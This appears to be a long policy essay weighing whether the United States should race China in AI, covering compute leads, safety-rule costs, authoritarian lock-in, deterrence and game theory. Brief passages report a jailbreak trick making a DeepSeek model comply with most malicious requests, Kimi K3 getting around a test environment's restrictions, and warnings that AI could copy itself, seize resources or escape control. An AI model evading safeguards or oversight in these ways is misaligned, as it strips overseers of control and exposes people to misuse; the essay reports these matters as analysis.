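Published research spreads progress even when companies keep their models private. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that learned a rival's method on release day would still need to train its own model, which might take three months. Ho also points out that researchers and ideas move in both directions.

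If a rival stole the weights of a leading model, it would close the gap at once, however fast each country had been moving. Alexander says that most American advances quickly spread to China or are stolen, but he doesn't estimate how much is theft. If the share is large, better security would protect the lead more than speed would, since advances that a company makes quickly but doesn't secure may end up helping its rival.

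Open-weight models now help American companies more than Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models in December, so Moonshot has little to learn from it, while American companies can study Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in detail. As long as Chinese companies publish their best work, an American company that had slowed down could use it to catch up. But they could stop publishing it. In April, Ho saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases.

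### How much would safety rules cost?

Alexander's estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* covers a much smaller change than a slowdown. He looked at two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law. These measures would mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

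He started from the budgets of two nonprofits that already run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With costs up 2%, a country that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger.

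If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, as he estimates, a 2% increase in costs amounts to a delay of about three to six days.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that he could be wrong by a factor of ten. His 1% figure comes from informal conversations, and it would be too low if training cost much less than he expected. By the same conversion, a 20% increase in costs would equal about one to two months of delay, a large part of a three-month lead. Delay is also hard to express as a percentage of cost. A law that made a company wait for a regulator's approval could delay it by half a year while adding almost nothing to its costs.

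Alexander replies that anyone worried about losses of that size should care far more about chips. Even a 20% increase in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 8.3-fold, whereas he thinks the proposed chip sales would have reduced it to about twofold. He adds that safety rules might help the United States. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. This is a good answer for the laws he examined, but he concedes that the United States could lose its lead under much stronger rules if China solved its chip shortage.

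He is more worried about rules for the people who use AI, such as a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess whether their systems discriminate. He thinks China's plan is to accept somewhat weaker models and put them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. In that contest, a rule that discouraged thousands of small businesses from using AI could do more harm than one that cost OpenAI a few million dollars.

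### If one company slows down alone

The leading American company's lead over the next is even shorter than the American lead over China. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google had 166. On 9 November, Anthropic took the lead with 174. If a company were one month ahead and slowed to half speed while its competitors kept their pace, it would lose its lead in two months.

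A company that slowed down and fell behind would lose customers and the revenue that pays for chips and researchers. Cheaper Chinese models add to the pressure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. The company might keep some customers who valued its caution, but few businesses would pay more for a weaker model for long.

If Anthropic alone slowed down, the United States would lose very little, because OpenAI or Google would take Anthropic's place and China would be no closer to the front. The world would also gain little extra time to make AI safe. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could keep their positions relative to one another, but their lead over China would begin to shrink.

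## How bad would it be if an authoritarian state led in AI?

How much a shrinking American lead matters depends on what China's government would do with a lead of its own. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the US government has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for it. In the second, the US government has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and army and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

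China trails slightly even in the second scenario, so Anthropic thinks near-parity would be dangerous. By most measures, the two countries were about that close in late 2026.

### The case for grave harm

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit on repression. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four tools that could strengthen autocracies: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that can make sense of all the world's electronic communications, propaganda, and AI that makes strategic decisions.

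According to Anthropic, Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. They still need police officers to make arrests. A government whose AI could watch everyone and direct armed drones would need far fewer officers, and it might outlast any past dictatorship because its AI enforcers would never mutiny. If nobody could remove or reform the regime any longer, that would be authoritarian lock-in. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns of "potentially permanent" repression. Permanence is a strong claim, because rulers die and their successors may fight over the AI systems. But even a few extra generations of dictatorship would be terrible for the people living under it.

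The same abundance of machine intelligence creates the military danger. Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. In September he wrote that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies" if they had a lead. According to Anthropic, China's army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

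Anthropic also thinks that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access and could have used the model against American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, responds to the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He sees some validity in this point, since Chinese law requires companies to report certain software flaws to the government. But the law is vague about who must report flaws and how serious the flaws must be.

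China could also export tools of political control. Anthropic says Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Ding doubts that such exports would spread authoritarianism to new countries, and he quotes two internet scholars who compare the fear to the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy everywhere. The internet did not liberate China or Iran, and the scholars see little reason to think Chinese infrastructure would make a free country repressive. This is a fair point about free countries, but surveillance technology can still help an already repressive government stay in power.

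Amodei's last reason is that Chinese developers would be less careful. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is decent evidence about misuse by customers, but weaker evidence about loss of control, which does not depend on how often a model refuses a request.

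Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its competitors Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the paper also recommends that Washington promote American AI abroad. Some of the company's other requests are harder to explain by profit. For example, Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of models that fail external safety tests, including Anthropic's.

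### What would make a lead decisive?

The worst of these outcomes, a permanent regime with power over everyone, requires more than a lead in AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to allow "complete world domination". Whether a technology provides that advantage depends on what everyone else has. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could overpower today's armies might fail against armies equipped with AI only a year older.

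*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical test. A government has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. In the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate effectively, some senior American officers favored a preventive war. Eisenhower rejected the idea, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." By this test, the United States did not have a decisive advantage, because it was unwilling to start such a war. A more ruthless government might have started one, which is one reason to care who leads in AI.

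For China to reach such a position, three things would have to happen:

1. Chinese developers take the lead in AI models.
2. China turns that lead into usable capability, such as better weapons and hacking.
3. That capability gives China power that its rivals can neither match nor deter.

### Would better models make China stronger?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had AI in more of its factories and vehicles. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to use AI in the economy and another to use it in national security.

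The United States and China are quite likely to split the lead in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, predicts that American companies will stay ahead in the most advanced models while China gains ground in robots, factories and cheap AI for export. It calls this an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and warns that selling advanced American chips to China makes it more likely.

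A small lead in AI models might be worth more to China than to the United States because China is strong in manufacturing. Critics often argue that a lead in models is overrated because it doesn't replace factories and supply chains. If a model designs a better drone, someone still has to mine the minerals and build it. Amodei argued in 2025 that China could pull ahead militarily even if the two countries' models were equally good, partly because of its large industrial base.

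People also disagree about how fast armies can adopt new AI. Anthropic says that a regime could deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those with uses throughout an economy, and found that they take decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, and it affected communications, transport and logistics more than weapons. He adds that China is often slow to adopt new technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though Alibaba is a strong supplier.

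One reader replied that Ding's argument gives too little weight to AI that improves itself. Ding does consider this, and answers with an experiment in which OpenAI built a product without any handwritten code. For a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and an army would have to make much larger changes.

His history is persuasive for drones and logistics, which depend on factories and training, but less so for hacking. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker could presumably have found many of the same bugs just as fast. That is why Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra says in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that a lead of six to nine months in hacking already matters. He estimates that the American lead would be closer to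 18 months without distillation.

### Could rivals catch up?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that leads in technology rarely change the balance of power. Cars made Karl Benz and Henry Ford rich but did not let Germany or the United States rule the world, and every developed country has them now. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks stealth bombers are a better comparison for AI, since America's rivals had planes that were only slightly worse.

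A lead matters more when progress is faster. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, a gap an army can usually cope with. Amodei's three-year lead would equal thirty years. That is much smaller than the gap between medieval swordsmen and modern marines, but the world went from the biplanes of 1915 to the atomic bomb in thirty years. A long lead during very fast progress could therefore be decisive, though today's gaps probably would not be.

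In what researchers call a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability within days. A short lead might then be enough for the leader to gain weapons decades ahead of anyone else's before a rival responded. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that today's kind of AI would take months or years to make that jump, because training takes so long. Several developers would then be improving their AI quickly at the same time, and none would be far ahead.

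The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang at length. He doubts that the United States could keep superintelligence to itself and, like Graylin, sees no finish line. Even Anthropic grants that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. That weakens the case for urgency, because a country that falls behind in a continuing contest may get another chance.

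### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

China could become much stronger than its rivals and still be unable to dictate to a country that can destroy its cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without overturning the nuclear balance, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn that balance too. Subnuclear dominance might let China cripple an opponent's networks or win a regional war, but only a strategic monopoly would put the survival of the United States at China's mercy.

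Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could weaken this ability, for example by locating submarines and warheads or by helping autonomous weapons destroy the systems leaders use to give orders. A missile defense that never failed would have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But the defender may not have much time to prepare. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031.

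Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and V the value of winning. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, a strike is worthwhile only if

V > D × (1 − π) / π.

An attack with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain from winning exceeds the damage the attacker would suffer if it failed. At 90%, the gain need only exceed a ninth of that damage, and at 99%, about a hundredth. AI would therefore have to make a disarming strike very reliable to tempt a cautious government, although a government that valued world domination highly enough might accept worse odds. For AI itself, the model cannot settle the disputed question of whether the first country to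 build AGI would dominate everyone else and face no credible retaliation, because the paper assumes that it would.

On present evidence, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that a state with usable AI capability would gain power that other states couldn't deter. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows what weapons a superintelligence could invent.

### What would the winner do?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects, or bomb them after persuading the United Nations to ban rival systems. It could share the technology with China's government in return for its cooperation. Or it could enjoy a year of fast growth while China, now certain that AGI is possible, raced to catch up.

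Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Once the United States had the bomb, other countries wanted one too. The mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to attack Moscow at once might have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to do it, so getting the bomb first wasn't much of a victory.

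Amodei's partial answer is for democracies to withhold chips from adversaries, share them among themselves, and make their coalition attractive enough that most countries eventually join. Anthropic would use the extra months to repair weaknesses in computer security and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position. These are sensible uses of a temporary lead, and they don't require military strikes on data centers. But even in Anthropic's favorable scenario, China reaches America's 2028 capabilities in 2029 or 2030. Everyone would then face the same dangers with somewhat better defenses.

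Gwern's question also applies to China. A year's lead would be of limited use to the Chinese government too, unless it were willing to do things that the US government would not.

### If the advantage were decisive

People can accept that AI might let a country dominate the world and still oppose racing to build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions behind the race and argue that they make racing self-defeating. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. It could provide a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. A rival that learned of such a project might also attack it before it was finished.

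Alexander makes a similar complaint about people who say that AI is too ordinary to need much safety work but so powerful that America must build it first. He thinks that if AI could improve itself without limit overnight, its makers would almost certainly lose control of it. But progress might be fast enough for a three-year lead to be decisive and still slow enough for developers to fix problems as they arise. The case for racing is strongest in that scenario.

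An AI that obeyed its owners could be dangerous even if those owners were American. Katzke and Futerman argue that control over such a system would concentrate far more power than democratic checks could handle, especially if a government had built it quickly and in secret. Amodei concedes much of this. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. In his January essay, he called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate uses of AI.

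The position of Amodei's company shows how hard the distinction is to draw in practice. Claude runs in classified American networks through partners that include Palantir, whose software immigration agents use to track down migrants. The Decoder says this doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home. Mowshowitz goes further and writes that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. The harm from a Chinese lead should therefore be compared with the harm from a realistic American lead, though the two governments aren't equivalent, since Americans can still vote theirs out.

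### Comparing the two dangers

The fourth step of the competition argument weighs these two dangers. Let a be the amount by which slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese lead, and c the amount by which it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Racing is better only if

a × (badness of a Chinese lead) > c × (badness of catastrophe).

If slowing AI development raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5, racing is the better choice only if a Chinese lead would be more than a quarter as bad as catastrophe. Other estimates give very different thresholds.

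| Slowing adds to the chance of a Chinese lead | Slowing removes from the chance of catastrophe | How bad a Chinese lead must be for racing to win |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.01 points | More than 1/2,000 as bad as catastrophe |
| 20 points | 1 point | More than 1/20 as bad |
| 20 points | 5 points | More than 1/4 as bad |
| 20 points | 10 points | More than 1/2 as bad |
| 5 points | 5 points | Worse than catastrophe |

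LeCun, who puts the whole risk below 0.01%, would be in the top row at most, and racing is an easy choice for him. Amodei is much further down. He thinks one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. If that worked, slowing down would add very little to the chance of a Chinese lead, so he can regard such a lead as a grave danger and still reject racing. But the benefit of slowing down shrinks if less careful Chinese developers use the time to get ahead.

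How bad a Chinese lead would be depends on how likely it is to become decisive. Suppose permanent Chinese domination would be half as bad as extinction, and a temporary lead one-hundredth as bad. With the original figures of 20 and 5 points, racing is the better choice only if a Chinese lead has more than a 49% chance of becoming decisive. Someone who thinks China would have a 70% chance of turning its lead into usable capability, and that this capability would then have a 70% chance of being impossible to match or deter, is almost exactly at that threshold. Someone who puts each step at 50% gets a 25% chance overall, and should prefer to slow down.

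People also disagree about how bad domination would be. Alexander thinks the choice between Xi Jinping and an American president matters too little to justify risking human survival. He argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with superintelligence. This seems too optimistic, because a ruler who fears no revolt has no need to please anyone, and governments have often persecuted minorities who posed no threat to them. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction will accept much more risk to prevent it than Alexander would.

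Much of the harm Amodei describes would not depend on China leading. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls his argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. Their suffering matters, but their government could watch them with models a year behind the best American ones. Racing would do little to prevent that, so their suffering is a weak reason to race. Chip controls might do more, and the United States could keep them while slowing down.

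## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

People who fear a Chinese lead usually assume that China's government is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. They also use "race" to mean ordinary competition in AI or the pursuit of AGI, and each of these three claims requires different evidence.

| What China might be doing | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Competing in AI generally | Strong models, wide use of AI in business and government, subsidies, exports |
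| Aiming at AGI | Companies or official plans that name AGI as a goal, with research and budgets to match |
| Running a state effort to reach superintelligence first | Leaders who say that being first would bring dominance, a single project with most of the country's best chips, growing secrecy |

China is competing in AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models, and the best of them are months behind the American frontier. CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a China Daily commentary, describes a growing perception that China has gone from catching up to being one of the world's leading AI powers. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Americans tend to define the contest as a race to AGI. Americans who hear that China is competing hard can therefore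 easily conclude that it is trying to build superintelligence.

### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues against that conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He writes that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He says the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people who tell it gain from the investment and light regulation it brings. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mainly among American companies.

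ÓhÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw today's methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it in the form that Silicon Valley describes. They wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash program like the Manhattan Project. The government was trying to get more compute and data to companies of all sizes, and in April 2025 it passed a law promising private businesses stronger rights, which suggests that it was not preparing to take over the industry.

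Official plans mostly fit this account. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industries, most urgently to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that can greatly benefit a country even if it wasn't the first to have them.

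Published plans are only moderately good evidence, because a government that hoped to dominate the world might not announce it. Hiding the project would be harder. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so to outrun the American companies the state would probably have to put the country's best chips into one project. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are still training rival models, and Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models. Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far. However, Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips, though a government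 might take that precaution with any valuable industry.

ÓhÉigeartaigh concedes that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. He and Loke also accept that the two countries will remain rivals in AI for now. Their claim is about what China was trying to do when they wrote, so even if it was right in 2025, it could become false if Beijing's goals changed.

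### What the Chinese companies want

China's AI companies are more ambitious than its official plans. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have also said they want to build it. By late 2026 some Chinese AI companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

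jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, that may change. The usual explanation of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is that an AI system would train its successor without human help, so a company that builds such a system will have to think about superintelligence too.

Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan praised China's success in applying AI throughout society and contrasted it with the American fixation on AGI. Research by CSET, a center at Georgetown University, supports their criticism of the United States, but CSET argues that China can be ahead in applying AI and still be interested in AGI.

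The companies' budgets are small relative to their ambitions. By the spring of 2026, Z.ai had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing combined. In testimony to a House committee that April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited a forecast that the big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. He also cited Alibaba's plan, one of the largest in China, to invest a little over $50 billion over three years. Alibaba is only one company, but ten companies investing at that rate would still spend far less than the American total. The state could add to this spending. Amadori and colleagues mention that the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in funding, though this was for robotics as well as AI.

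It matters whether Chinese companies spend less because they want to or because they have to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts China's approach with an American obsession with AGI. Chan, quoted in Transformer, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and wide adoption, because of both Beijing's policies and the industry's constraints. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says betting everything on bigger models would make little sense for companies with few advanced chips and less capital. Whatever part of the difference is due to scarcity could disappear once Huawei makes more chips or Washington allows more sales to China.

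But some of the difference comes from a scientific disagreement. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, think true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. An American success with language models might change their minds, but having more chips wouldn't.

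The second step of the competition argument, that a rival will not slow down if we do, holds even if the Chinese state isn't racing, as long as Moonshot and Alibaba keep improving their models to win customers. ÓhÉigeartaigh's case therefore doesn't show that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It is more relevant to the fourth and fifth steps. A government that thinks of AI as a kind of electricity is less likely to be planning to dominate the world with it, and would give up less by agreeing not to build superintelligence.

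### How worried is Beijing?

Chinese officials have talked for several years about the risk of losing control of AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press "the stop button". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

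These quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, campaigns for an international ban and chose statements that make China look willing to cooperate. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how much time Chinese officials spend on the subject. Xi's remark still matters because of his position.

Regulators have written the same concern into official documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control. The regulator's 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. A more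 recent framework, according to Thorbecke, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In May 2026, regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. Regulators have some reason to worry about Chinese models as well as American ones, since in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

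In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But jacquesthibs, who reports Sheehan's reading, cautions that some people may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The essay does not call for slowing AI development.

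It is good evidence that the fear of extinction has become a respectable subject within the Party, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership will do. Other official bodies are calmer. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought loss of control was unlikely soon.

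That ranking suggests that greater alarm in Beijing about superintelligence might not slow China down. Chinese officials who doubt that superintelligence is near have little reason to fear it or race for it. If they came to believe it was near, they would have more reason to do both. Fear and racing already coexist at the American companies, where Amodei fears superintelligence but is still building more powerful models.

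New laws would be better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risk. According to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo, who handles AI at the Foreign Ministry, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up work on a broader AI law. But the government has been working on such a law since mid-2023. Like most Western safety rules, the law could cover testing and security without limiting how capable a model may be.

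### The missile gap

Americans have badly overestimated a rival's program before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year after the missile test, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs ready for use in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Some politicians and journalists predicted thousands. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

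In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the true number at about four. By then the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union.

Satellite photographs exposed the mistake. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding the missiles, but they had covered too little of the country to rule them out, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights had together. Over the next year, more satellite photographs showed that most of the predicted missile sites did not exist.

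Several people and institutions benefited from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, wanted more bombers and missiles, and its contractors expected to build them. Kennedy won the election narrowly, although nobody can say how many votes the issue brought him. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited, and he encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but did not want to reveal the secret flights that gave him reason to doubt it.

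Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the AI industry's lobbying. They write that in past cases, groups with privileged access to information who stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit that description fairly well, since they know more than officials about what the technology can do and many want lighter rules or government contracts. Some executives may believe what they say, as some Air Force officers did.

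The comparison fails in one important way. The missile gap was a mistake about hardware that the Soviets kept hidden, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, and the results show that Chinese companies are close behind. Analysts may overlook a private Chinese model that is a few months better, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 100. Tests can't show why the Chinese government supports the company that made Kimi, because the model would get the same scores whether Beijing wanted more productive factories or control of the world. If Americans are making a similar mistake today, it is probably about China's intentions.

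Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. Someone who sees no Chinese crash program today could be making the same mistake, although a data center large enough to compete with American ones would be much easier to photograph than a bomb laboratory was in 1949.

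A real arms race followed the false missile gap. Kennedy's government built 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after it learned that the gap didn't exist. The Soviets were far behind and knew that the Americans knew it, so in 1962 they placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

### How American choices could change China's aims

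Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, the American race narrative may make it feel compelled to start. Talk of global dominance makes coming second look more dangerous, and Chinese officials who doubt that AGI is close may take American spending as evidence that well-informed people disagree with them.

A small change in Chinese leaders' views might be enough to make them start a crash program, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the program would cost $200 billion and halve the chance of an American monopoly on superintelligence, which they would regard as equivalent to losing $5 trillion. If they think the chance of such a monopoly is 5%, the program is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $5 trillion = $125 billion to them, so they don't start it. If they raise their estimate to 10%, the program is worth $250 billion and they start it, even though they still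 think an American monopoly very unlikely. They would also start it if they kept the estimate at 5% but came to see the loss as twice as bad.

In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security. But the best defense against a model that finds software flaws may be to have an equally good model and find the flaws first, so even a defensive policy could lead China to build more capable AI.

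American restraint might have the opposite effect, but only if Beijing recognized it as restraint. Amodei's proposal came with strict chip controls, and the Global Times called it a Cold War tactic. ÓhÉigeartaigh identifies a deeper difficulty, that the two sides may not agree about what they are competing over. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the two sides' leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the bombs were. A Chinese official who thinks of AI as the next electricity might see a sincere American warning as a trick to hold China back. An American who thinks superintelligence could decide the fate of the world might see a Chinese plan for factory robots as a bid for world domination.

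If China's aims changed, people outside the country would probably see signs of it before its leaders announced anything. The government might move chips from Alibaba and Moonshot to a single national project, or tell the companies to stop publishing their best models. A company could also stop publishing for commercial reasons, so a halt would mean little unless several companies stopped at once.

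## What does game theory say about racing to build something dangerous?

Whether China's leaders would join a race depends partly on what they expect the United States to do, and vice versa. Game theory studies decisions like this, in which the result of each side's choice depends on the other's. It can show which beliefs would make racing sensible, but not what either government wants. A moderate chance of catastrophe means the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that competition rules out a slowdown.

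### How danger changes the game

Suppose two countries must each choose to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, because racing is expensive and makes war more likely. If one races while the other slows down, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| Our choice | We get this if they slow down | We get this if they race |
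|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A country gains a point by racing whatever the other country does, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners who would both be better off if they both stayed silent, but who each have a reason to confess. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would slow down would still do better by racing.

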